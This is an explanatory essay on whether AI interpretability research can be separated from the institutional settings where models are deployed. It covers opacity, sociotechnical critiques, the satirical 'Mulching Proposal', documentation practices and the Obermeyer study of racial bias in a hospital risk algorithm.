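# Can interpretability research be separated from the settings in which AI models are used?

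## What interpretability research studies, and the claim that it cannot be separated from its setting

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to make the workings or outputs of AI models understandable to people. Many researchers use the name "explainable AI" for mostly the same work. The field developed alongside machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, because machine learning produces programs whose rules nobody wrote down. Banks, hospitals, courts and governments use such programs to make or inform decisions about people, and those harmed by a decision often cannot find out how it was made, which is usually called the "black box" problem.

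Interpretability researchers try to explain how AI models work internally. Critics from law, philosophy and the social study of technology reply that much of the harm from AI comes from a model's setting: the organisations that build, sell and use it, the rules those organisations work under, the data they gather and the money they hope to make. If the critics are right, a researcher could explain a model perfectly without helping the people it affects.

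### What a trained model is

A model, in this sense, is a rule for turning inputs into outputs. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour 2024) gives the example of content moderation, where the input is information about a social media post and the output is 1 if the post contains offensive language and 0 if it does not. Developers collect posts that people have already labelled, fix a large set *H* of candidate rules, and have a computer search for the rule *h* in *H* with the smallest error, or "loss", *L*(*h*). The loss measures the number or seriousness of the errors *h* makes on the labelled posts. The rule the search selects is the trained model, which the platform runs on new posts.

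The developers chose the examples, the candidate rules and the measure of error, but not the rule itself. The setting has already influenced that rule. If the people who labelled the posts mistook a dialect for abuse, the model will probably repeat the mistake.

### Three families of methods

Inherently interpretable models are simple enough for a person to read. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the area, gives the example of a model that screens for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops and starts during sleep. A doctor adds 4 points if the patient is 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 if it reaches 40, and subtracts 6 if the patient is a woman. A man of 62 with high blood pressure and an index of 32 scores 10, while a woman with the same record scores 4. Anyone can check the score by adding up the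 points, and can see what would change it.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin 2018) argues that developers should use models of this kind wherever the stakes are high. The standard worry is that they will be less accurate, since the best model in a readable subset of *H* can at most equal the best model in all of *H*. But it may well equal it, or come close. Fazelpour notes that many quite different models often perform about equally well on the same task, and one of them may be simple. This is hardly an option for chatbots, though, because a points table can't write an essay.

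A post-hoc explanation describes why a model produced an output, without changing the model. Suppose the moderation model flags a post and the writer wants to know why. The well-known method LIME makes many copies of the post with different words missing, runs each copy through the model, and fits a simple rule to the results. If the flag tends to disappear when a particular word is missing, LIME attributes the flag mostly to that word. Researchers call an explanation that scores how much each input counted for or against the output a feature attribution.

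The simple rule is only an approximation. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt warns that a local approximation is accurate only for one slice of the model, and that people should treat it as a tool for arriving at explanations, although the field often calls the approximation itself "the explanation". *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) quotes LIME's inventors acknowledging that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

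Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of neural networks, which are models built from many layers of simple connected units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, contrasts it with methods that identify which inputs or internal parts correlate with a behaviour. Mechanistic researchers try to work out what algorithm the network carries out, and they test their answers by intervening on the network. With the moderation model, a researcher might find a pattern of internal activity that rises whenever a post contains an insult. She then suppresses the pattern and runs the same posts again. If the model stops flagging the insulting posts but still flags the others, she has evidence that the pattern helps cause the model to flag insults.

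### Secrecy, illiteracy and complexity

All three families treat complexity as the main obstacle, whether they avoid it, approximate it or take it apart. But a decision is opaque whenever somebody cannot see how it came about, and complexity is only one possible cause. Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in a 2016 article that later writers often cite. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state body hides how a system works to protect itself, and possibly to deceive. The second is technical illiteracy, because reading code is a specialist skill. The third is complexity, because learning algorithms optimise over a great many dimensions at once and people do not reason on that scale.

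*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), a paper on explanation in automated decisions, concludes that explanation methods can help with technical illiteracy and complexity, but that secrecy is hard to solve and in some cases nobody wants to solve it. The verdict on illiteracy seems a little generous, because the same paper observes that simplified versions of complex models often stay technical and require a fair amount of expertise. Somebody still has to translate them for the person who lost the loan or the job. The conclusion about secrecy is hard to dispute, since a firm that refuses to show outsiders its model has little reason to show them an explanation of it.

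Everyday talk of black boxes confuses being complicated with being proprietary. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for data analysts, defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for a human to understand or proprietary. A proprietary model can be as simple as the apnoea score.

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that much of the opacity is a choice. Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that competitors would copy the system or that the people it judges would "game" it. Cofone and Strandburg find the gaming defence much weaker than it sounds. Disclosure makes serious gaming likely only if the system relies on imperfect proxies for what it is supposed to measure, and people can easily change those proxies without becoming more deserving of a good result. For example, a borrower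 who starts paying on time after learning that a lender considers missed payments has not gamed the system. They consider even complexity partly a choice, because the decision-maker picks the type of model. An organisation with an inscrutable model can still disclose what it built the model to achieve and which data it used.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, goes further and treats all inscrutability as a product of power. He argues that the people who run a system must have had reasons for thinking it fit for its purpose, and that outsiders can demand those reasons without understanding every mechanism. This is useful for governance, but it does not solve the scientific problem. Kroll grants that learning technologies are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism. A company may choose to deploy a neural network and still be unable to say why it gave a particular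 answer. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which power structures cause, from "standard" opacity, which the method of processing causes.

### Looking across a system

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that overcoming both the secrecy and the complexity would still not be enough. They write that people who call for transparency assume that observing a system gives insight, that insight adds up to knowledge of how the system works, and that this knowledge lets people govern it. They list ten places where this chain of assumptions can break. Four of them matter most for models, though not all four count against interpretability research.

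Exposing a corrupt practice may change nothing if those responsible do not mind the shame, or if no institution is ready to act on what has come out. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, firms that trade in personal information, whose industry had so far withstood calls for transparency. None of the three families of methods helps here, because a method such as feature attribution does not provide a regulator to act on its results.

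Ananny and Crawford also point to technical limits. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with full access to the system could not say precisely where the fault lay. This is a good argument that disclosing code is not sufficient, and also for interpretability research, which exists because people with access to a system still could not understand it.

A related limit is that seeing a system differs from understanding it. People learn how a complicated system behaves by handling it, changing its parts and watching how it responds to its surroundings. Mechanistic researchers could fairly reply that they do this when they suppress a pattern and rerun the posts. But their experiments usually cover only the model, while the surroundings Ananny and Crawford describe include people and institutions.

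Systems also change, sometimes quickly, so even the full code and training data would give only a snapshot. An explanation of last spring's moderation model may be useless for a complaint about today's model.

Ananny and Crawford propose looking *across* a system instead of inside it. They mean what many writers call a sociotechnical system, a model and its setting treated as one thing that produces outcomes. Looking across the moderation system would mean asking who labelled the training posts and under what instructions, what the advertisers will tolerate, how many human reviewers handle appeals, and whether anybody reads the appeals. They accept that access to the code may be necessary for holding a system to account, but deny that it is sufficient. The drawback of their proposal is that an investigator who must look across everything has no obvious place to stop, and they supply questions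 more than a procedure.

Writers in this tradition also differ over how much they claim. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, summarises the sociotechnical view as the claim that nobody can understand a model's *behaviour* apart from the institutions that deploy it. Fazelpour makes the narrower claim that judging a model's *social impacts* requires looking at the technical, psychological and social processes around it as well as at its properties. The narrower claim is much easier to defend. The apnoea score gives the same man 10 points in any hospital, but what happens to him afterwards depends on whether the hospital has a sleep clinic.

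### The harms the critics have in mind

Three harms come up again and again in this criticism, and each of them can survive a good explanation of the model.

Opaque regulation is government, or something close to it, by criteria that people cannot see. New York City, for example, assigns pupils to schools with an algorithm that combines priority rules and random numbers. According to Cofone and Strandburg, officials do not disclose the process to parents, citing trade secrecy and the fear that people would game it. A method for interpreting neural networks would not help these parents, because the city is withholding the information they need.

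Private suppliers make this harm worse. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay on how American governments buy AI, cites a study of 157 uses of AI in federal agencies, nearly half of which came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. The Freedom of Information Act, the American law that lets anyone request government records, covers only records that an agency controls and exempts trade secrets, so a vendor that licenses software to an agency can often keep it from public view. The essay criticizes explainability because a vendor can give each person an understandable reason for a decision without revealing anything it regards as a trade secret, and the public still has no say in whether the agency should use the system. The essay considers the technical debate important, since better explanations may improve the tools, but objects when explanation replaces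 disclosure to the public.

The second harm is surveillance. In *Data over dialogue*, a thesis on AI in medicine, Hatherley (2023) says that medical models could intensify government surveillance of marginalised groups. He mentions the risk in passing and does not try to measure it. A health agency that uses a model to pick out people for monitoring will watch them just as closely after a researcher has explained the model, and perhaps with more confidence. Ananny and Crawford add that the powerful have often imposed visibility on the weak. In the eighteenth century, New York's "lantern laws" required enslaved Black, mixed-race and Indigenous people to carry lamps if they went out unaccompanied after dark. A demand for "more transparency" does not settle the political question of who becomes visible to whom.

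Commercialisation, the third harm, occurs when a system is made to serve profit at the expense of the people who use it. Kroll observes that it is hard to tell why an advertising system showed a particular person a particular advertisement, and that companies pay to keep such systems running anyway because the systems bring in clicks and money. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* suggests that it is more useful to examine the business model, because we understand why a site promotes some content over other content once we know that its sole objective is to hold people's attention for advertisers. The business model explains what a feed generally promotes, but not why it ranked one video above another on a given morning, and a regulator investigating a specific harm might need to know both.

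### Separate as science, as explanation or as remedy

"Can interpretability be separated from its setting?" is really several questions, and people who seem to disagree about it are often answering different ones.

One of them is the scientific question of whether findings about a model are true or false regardless of its setting. The case for separation looks strong. The apnoea score takes 6 points off for women whether a public hospital or an insurer uses it, and some researchers accordingly think of interpretability as a natural science that studies models instead of cells. The setting does influence which models people study and what they look for, but that is true of medicine and geology too. The more serious difficulty is that findings may not apply beyond the task studied. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), a paper on why findings in the field so seldom lead to action, notes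 that many mechanistic studies of language models examine the prediction of a single next token (a word or piece of a word), whereas people in ordinary use get long answers. Findings about the short task may not hold for the long one, which limits what they cover, but researchers can deal with this in the usual way, by testing under realistic conditions.

Whether facts about a model are enough to explain its outputs depends on what the person asking wants to know. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* uses the example "Why is that car red?" One answer is that the paint reflects light of a certain wavelength, and another is that red is the owner's favourite colour. Both may be true, but each is useless to somebody who wanted the other. Similarly, someone who asks why a model flagged their post could be told that it contained a certain word, or that the people who labelled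 the training posts did not know the writer's dialect. Philosophers who favour socio-structural explanation hold that some outputs can be explained only by the second kind of answer, which cites social structures outside the model.

The last question is whether better understanding of a model reduces harm whatever its setting. Hardly anybody would say outright that it does. Fazelpour notes that people typically value interpretability as a means to something else, such as safety, trust or public accountability, and a means can fail. Mittelstadt lists plausible uses, including finding faults, detecting bias and helping regulators with audits, but each needs somebody with the authority and the will to act on the findings. People still disagree about how often such people are present, and whether explanations make them more likely to act.

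Evidence from inside the field is mixed at best. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* reports that at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer mark them as insufficiently actionable. That figure alone proves little, since a single reviewer's complaint was enough to count a paper and most papers received no such complaint. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* also cites an earlier analysis of how other researchers use interpretability work, which found that most citations are for its ideas rather than for changes to how people train, design or evaluate models.

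One can consistently hold that what interpretability research finds is true regardless of where a model is used, but that whether the findings help people depends on the setting. Suppose engineers at a video platform suppress and amplify patterns inside the model that picks the next clip, and correctly find that it favours clips that make viewers a little anxious, because anxious viewers keep watching. The finding would still be correct if a public broadcaster ran the same model. A broadcaster that wanted contented viewers could use it to train a better model, but a platform that sells advertising by the minute could use it to select anxiety-inducing clips more efficiently, leaving viewers worse off as a result.

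Some interpretability researchers say something similar of their own work. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) presents a method for studying the internals of language models. Its statement on societal impact lists benefits such as debugging and bias detection, but warns that insight into models may enable malicious manipulation, create misplaced confidence in safety tools and "distract attention from broader social and governance measures". Such statements are routine in conference papers, so this one is weak evidence of conviction. Still, the researchers published the method while acknowledging that it might do harm, and there is no contradiction in doing both.

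## A satirical proposal that passes every fairness and transparency check

A company can explain its model fully and still use it to do something terrible. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) made this point in *A Mulching Proposal*, a satire written for a conference on human-computer interaction. It is a straight-faced report on how they audited and improved a system that picks out old people for a company to turn into food.

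The imaginary company, Logan-Nolan Industries, first pays volunteers, renders them into slurry and sells the slurry as a substitute for hash browns, bananas and butter. Too few people volunteer, so it builds a model that searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties. A second program estimates from their photographs whether they are over 60. Drones then collect anyone identified as meeting both criteria. Focus groups dislike the plan, and the company calls in researchers to apply fairness, accountability and transparency, three principles that have their own research field.

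### The audit

To check fairness, the researchers test the system on 900 photographs of staff and their relatives, who consented "through their employment contracts". The system tags 44.6% of white cisgender (not transgender) men for mulching, but only 11.2% of African-American cisgender women and 3.2% of white transgender women. The engineers then gather data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, trans people and people of colour, and add it to the model. Every group's rate is now between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white cisgender men is unchanged, so the system has become fairer only by selecting more people from the other groups.

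For accountability, the drone now tells people that the company has selected them and gives them ten seconds to object. Those who object speak to a human operator, called a "death doula", who can reverse the decision. After a mulching, the company sends the family the serial numbers of the products that contain their relative and allows 30 days for an appeal. The company can't bring the relative back but will supply another old person at a discount.

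For transparency, the drone lists the variables the model considered, such as Facebook friends and birthday cards received, with the person's score on each. This list is much like the feature attributions that interpretability researchers produce, and nothing in the story suggests it is wrong. The company also puts up warning signs, promises not to sue outsiders who examine its software, and opens a website where anyone can upload a photograph and try the model.

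After the audit, the company still kills old people who never agreed to die. It also benefits from the audit, which has increased both surveillance and commercialisation. Its executives welcome the new notices as free advertising, the website brings in more data, and the company gathers more information on people's social lives so that its staff can address them in their own language. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that they have treated every moral problem as a fault of implementation, which better data or design could fix, and have ignored whether killing old people is wrong in principle.

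### What the satire proves

The point of the satire is that someone who checks a system for fairness, accountability and transparency takes its purpose as given and asks only how evenly and openly the system serves it. A system with a monstrous purpose can therefore pass all three checks, so passing them does not show that a system is acceptable.

One imaginary case is enough to show that passing these checks doesn't guarantee that a system is acceptable, but the checks can still be useful. An accountant who finds a company's books accurate has not approved of its business, but accurate books are still worth having. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, gives a real example. In 2019 Raji and Buolamwini retested commercial face classifiers a year after an audit called Gender Shades. The companies named in the audit had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned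 women, while a company it had not named had made no such improvement. The audit made a difference, though whether anyone should be classifying faces is a separate question.

One could also deny that the mulching machine passes the checks. Keyes and colleagues first define an accountable system as one that is answerable to the people subject to it. When they apply the principle, they reduce it to a way of dealing with failures and inaccuracies, and the satire depends on this change. People who could properly hold Logan-Nolan to account would shut it down, just as welfare recipients in Amsterdam objected to a fraud model's purpose and not only to its mistakes. The satire therefore counts mainly against a narrow version of the checks, though that version is also the easiest to carry out.

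A more serious charge is that the checks do harm, because researchers who help to improve a bad system make it respectable. The satire illustrates this charge but is not evidence for it, since Keyes and colleagues invented the company and its reactions. The satire also makes judging a system's purpose look easier than it is. Mulching is obviously wrong, but people disagree in good faith about whether a court should use a computer's prediction to decide who gets bail.

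### Five abstraction traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues make the same point without satire in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), using bail as their main example. In computer science, abstraction means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Researchers on fair machine learning usually draw the boundary around the model and try to make it fair. Selbst and colleagues call this a category error. They argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as criminal justice, of which the model is only one part. They describe five traps that this kind of abstraction can lead to.

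| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out parts of the system that affect whether the outcome is fair | A developer guarantees that a bail score limits racial disparity, but judges follow the score only some of the time |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it does not suit | A developer reuses a model for picking good employees to predict which defendants are dangerous |
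| Formalism | Treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness | A developer equates discrimination with failing the American "80% rule" on selection rates, which in law only begins the argument |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how the tool changes the people around it | Judges who see a score for dangerousness give less thought to rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer involves technology | A county refines its bail score when it could simply release people charged with non-violent crimes |

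Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers work through the traps in reverse, beginning with whether to build anything. The mulching machine would be rejected at that first step, whereas designers who start from a model and work outwards never consider dropping it. The answer may sometimes be to build, though. Selbst and colleagues concede that the unaided judgments of probation officers and judges leave plenty of room for bias, so a court that rejects a bail score is not necessarily choosing the fairer option. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the traps into questions for developers.

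The earlier proposal to look across a whole system left investigators with no obvious place to stop. Selbst and colleagues suggest including at least one technical element and one social one, and stating which parts of the system a claim of fairness covers. This is workable but sets a low standard, which Logan-Nolan could meet by counting its death doulas as the social element.

They also see a use for interpretability. To let defendants contest a bail score, they suggest combining an interpretable model with a formal process in which a defence lawyer can challenge the score before the judge. The model's explanation is useful there because the court has a procedure for acting on it.

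### Interpretability as a means to an end

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), questions whether there is a "black box problem" at all. She argues that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technical feature provides it. One source of confusion is that the causes of an output are not the same as a justification for it. In a passage quoted in Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, she compares giving a causal account of a neural network to describing how your neurons are firing when someone asks why you gave an answer.

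Her main argument is that people who ask for interpretability often want it for the sake of something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that it was not discriminatory. There may be other ways to get these things. Someone who calls the lack of interpretability "the problem" has mistaken one possible solution for the problem, and will probably overlook the others.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) supports her. Bommasani and colleagues examined real decisions at several employers that used screening models from one vendor, pymetrics. The vendor tries to remove bias from each model, and its researchers had earlier compared selection rates across groups and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny by American standards. When Bommasani and colleagues separated the results by position, they found adverse impact on Black applicants,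 meaning a disproportionately low selection rate, in 10.62% of positions. They found it by counting outcomes, without interpreting a model. But a count does not identify which part of an applicant's assessment produced the gap. An engineer trying to close the gap would probably want to know that, so interpretability may be useful for repairing discrimination even if it isn't needed to detect it.

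Krishnan accepts that her case for abandoning the concept is not decisive, and several philosophers have tried to rescue it. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2021) deals with the vagueness by asking who wants the explanation. Different people have different questions about a system, and a good explanation answers the question a person needs answered to do their job.

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that explanations are means to an end and builds a framework in which researchers should state what they want to explain, to whom and why before choosing a method. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000, and that it would have agreed if she earned £45,000. Buchholz thinks this explanation is suited to contesting the decision but not to getting a loan next time, because it ignores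 causal relations outside the model. For example, if she changes jobs to earn more, the bank may count her short time in the new job against her.

Krishnan's advice to begin from the ends can also lead back to interpretability. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medicine prevents people from making sure that a model works beyond the patients it was developed on, and from helping doctors and machines decide well together. He compares three ways to achieve these goals, which are post-hoc explanation, reliance on a proven record of accuracy, and models that are interpretable by design, and he favours the last. Pedeferri adds that people have a right to know how others reach decisions about them. For anyone who believes this, an explanation is partly an end in itself, and Krishnan's argument does not address that reason for wanting one.

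Krishnan seems right that people should say what they want an explanation for. But matching means to ends doesn't establish which ends are decent. Logan-Nolan could easily complete Buchholz's framework by stating that it explains the selection to the person selected, using a list of scores, so that they don't resist.

### Documents and assessments

Much of this criticism comes from researchers in fairness, accountability and transparency, and the field has responded by documenting more of the setting in which models are used. The best-known document is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating such documents automatically, a model card records a model's intended use, evaluation conditions, performance and limitations. A data card records the data's source, its collection method and the people it represents. *Blueprints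 of Trust* (2025) proposes system cards, which cover the whole product, because risk depends on how data, model and product fit together.

Model cards are now almost universal, but many are thin. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in January 2026. All but two had a card and 75.2% had fields on safety, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which states what people may not do with the model. More popular models were no better documented. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analyzed 100 cards from the same site and found that roughly 60% mentioned uses the model was not meant for and only about 20% mentioned interpretability.

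Documents for buyers have a different weakness. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a 23-question form that American state and local governments give to AI vendors. They scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who filled them in or used them. Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, but 22 of the 39 forms received the lowest score on training data, and 21 gave no performance results. The forms do record purpose, then, but in the seller's words. Vendors said in interviews that they saw the form as a way to show off their products, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. This is uncomfortably close to the Logan-Nolan executives and their free advertising, and it supports the charge of respectability with some real evidence, which the satire could not provide. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are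 worthwhile as a way to start a conversation. An official who reads that a vendor manages bias through "a mandatory human review process" can at least ask what the reviewers do.

The largest developers seem to have become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure and found an average of about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the measurement, since the index scored some companies for the first time and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several points harder to earn. Companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release and what effects the models have, which a critic of the setting would want to know.

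Impact assessments come closest to addressing whether a system should exist. Reisman and colleagues proposed them in 2018, modelling them on environmental assessments. They called for an account of the system and its purpose before anyone deploys it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the version in Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act. Public bodies, and private firms that score people for credit or insurance, must assess certain high-risk systems before first use. They must record the purpose, the people affected, the specific risks, how the system will be overseen and what they will do if harm occurs.

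However, people who have to write down a system's purpose can still pursue a bad one. Another scheme in the same survey sorts systems into four levels by how reversible and long-lasting their effects are, how vulnerable the affected people are and what recourse those people have. The mulching machine would belong in the top level, which requires peer review, publication and a human in the loop. Logan-Nolan could meet those requirements with a conference paper, a website and a death doula.

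Most systems never undergo such checks. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports a regional study that documented 234 public-sector AI systems in Latin America and the Caribbean and found that almost none had been evaluated. It also describes light assessments of thirteen systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, which were cheap and found problems that developers could fix early. The developers showed goodwill but got no reward for it, so cost does not seem to be the main obstacle.

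## A hospital algorithm that used cost to stand for need

Many American hospitals have used an algorithm to find patients with complicated illnesses and offer them extra care. That purpose is decent, unlike the mulching machine's, so it took statistics to show the harm. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed that the algorithm put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. Critics of interpretability have used the case to argue that a correct explanation of a model can leave an injustice hidden. The case is also awkward for these critics, because analysts removed most of the measured bias by changing what the model predicted, without changing anything about the hospitals.

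### How the study worked

Hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give chronically ill people specially trained nurses and extra appointments, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help decide who gets a place. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) names Optum as the seller of the tool in the study.

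At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

Outsiders rarely get to see inside a commercial algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores and the quantity its developers had trained it to predict. They also had health records and insurance claims from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. This let them check whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same outcomes. If *R* is the score, *Y* is the outcome and E means "average", the algorithm is unbiased in this sense when

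E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white].

The algorithm failed when *Y* was illness but did well when *Y* was the cost of care. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

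The developers had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs. Black patients had $1,801 less in medical costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of their costs understated how ill they were. Nobody could have found the problem by looking for race among the inputs, because the developers had left race out.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to see how much this mattered. They swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably raise it less, because the simulation relied on knowing how ill patients turned out to be.

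They then trained three models of their own, using the same method and excluding race, each to predict a different outcome. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
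| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, but the model identified somewhat fewer of the most expensive patients. That matters to a hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

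### Two equally ill patients

Suppose Ann and Beth have the same four chronic illnesses, equally severe. Ann lives near a clinic and spent $12,000 on care last year. Beth has no car and loses pay whenever she sees a doctor, so she skipped appointments and spent $10,200. The gap between them is about the average gap in the study, and the other figures are invented. A simple model predicts next year's cost as

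$2,000 + $500 × (number of illnesses) + 0.7 × (last year's spending).

The algorithm predicts costs of $12,400 for Ann and $11,140 for Beth. If the programme's cut-off is $12,000 that year, Ann gets a nurse and Beth doesn't.

Suppose Beth's doctor asks for a feature attribution, which starts from an average patient (one illness and $7,000 of spending) and shows how much each input raised the prediction.

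| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the average patient | $7,400 | $7,400 |
| Four illnesses instead of one | +$1,500 | +$1,500 |
| Last year's spending | +$3,500 | +$2,240 |
| Predicted cost | $12,400 | $11,140 |

The attribution is perfectly faithful because the model is simple enough for the parts to add up exactly. It shows that past spending contributes most to both scores and accounts for all of the difference between them. But it doesn't show that Beth spent less because care was harder for her to get. A patient with milder forms of the same four illnesses, who spent $10,200 because she needed nothing more, would get the same attribution.

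An alert doctor might wonder why a measure of need depends so heavily on past spending, so the attribution is a clue. But it is slightly misleading, because the obvious response would be to delete past spending from the inputs, and the successful repair kept the inputs and changed the target. A feature attribution shows how the inputs produce the score but does not test whether the score predicts the right thing.

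### Explanations that cite society

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that some questions about a model's outputs need a socio-structural explanation. They accept ordinary interpretability methods for simple tasks. If a model labels a photograph "dog", a map of the pixels that mattered most may be enough. But they think that naming cost as the important input leaves out most of the answer to why an algorithm systematically disadvantaged Black patients.

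They illustrate the idea with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give a class of fifty one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A. Saying that she got it because she wrote an original and thoughtful final is true but inadequate, because other students may have done that too. She got it because her final was the best in the class and the teacher had decided to give only one A. The care programme works similarly. Only about 3% of scores can be above the 97th percentile, so whether Beth gets a nurse depends on other people's scores and how many nurses the hospital pays for, as well as on her own record.

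Their other example comes from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who distinguishes three explanations of why women remain economically worse off than men. The biological explanation is that women are naturally less capable of doing well-paid jobs. The individualistic explanation is that more women than men choose to put raising children ahead of a lucrative career. The structural explanation is that institutions, norms and the distribution of power put women at a disadvantage. The individualistic explanation may describe some women's choices, but it doesn't explain why caring for children hurts mothers financially so much more than fathers.

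Black patients' low predicted costs alone could have three explanations. These patients might be healthier, prefer to see doctors less often, or have a harder time getting care. The medical records rule out the first. Smart and Kasirzadeh favour the third, and attribute the low costs to exclusion, poor access and underinvestment in Black communities.

This seems broadly right, but the structural part of the explanation needs separate evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the gap in spending but didn't establish its cause. All their patients had insurance, so a simple lack of cover can't be the reason. They list other possibilities from earlier research, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination by doctors and distrust of medicine. The best evidence they cite is a trial in which Black patients were randomly assigned to Black or white doctors and took up more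 preventive care when the doctor was Black. None of this shows how much each cause contributes. "Structural racism" covers all of them, and a hospital that wanted to close the gap would need to know which ones mattered most.

An analyst can make such explanations more exact by drawing them as causal models, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, as Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*. She could draw arrows from ethnicity to access to care, and from access and illness to cost. Even if nobody has measured access, she can calculate how much her conclusions would change if its effect were larger or smaller. Kusner and Loftus warn that several diagrams can fit the same data equally well, so she still needs experiments and people who know the subject. But by drawing a diagram, she commits herself to claims that others could test.

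A structural explanation is also incomplete without the model. Black patients' access to care was the same before and after the researchers changed the algorithm's target, yet the bias fell by 84%, so unequal access can't by itself explain why the first version was so much more biased than the second. The choice of target doesn't fully explain the bias either, because a target based on cost would have done little or no racial harm if Black and white patients had got the same care for the same illnesses.

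Smart and Kasirzadeh do not really deny this. They say that social structures *partly* explain a model's outputs, and admit that their kind of explanation is not always useful and takes sociological knowledge that many engineers lack. In their hypothetical example, a hiring model prefers men for executive jobs, partly because it penalises career gaps, which women have more often because they do more of the childcare. They suggest four remedies. Three alter the model or its training data, so even people who insist on explanations from outside the model may end up repairing it. Only the fourth, a human review of candidates with career gaps, changes how the company uses the model.

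### The link between a model and the world

In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to learning from a complex model is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting what the model has learned to the thing people want to understand. More detail about the model's inner workings will not help much if that evidence is weak, but strong evidence can let us learn something from a model even when much of how it works remains obscure.

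Her example is a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But a more readable model trained on the same data had a rule that patients with asthma were at low risk. Asthma patients in the data were at low risk because hospitals put them straight into intensive care, so sending them home could have killed them. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned something similar, and did not use it.

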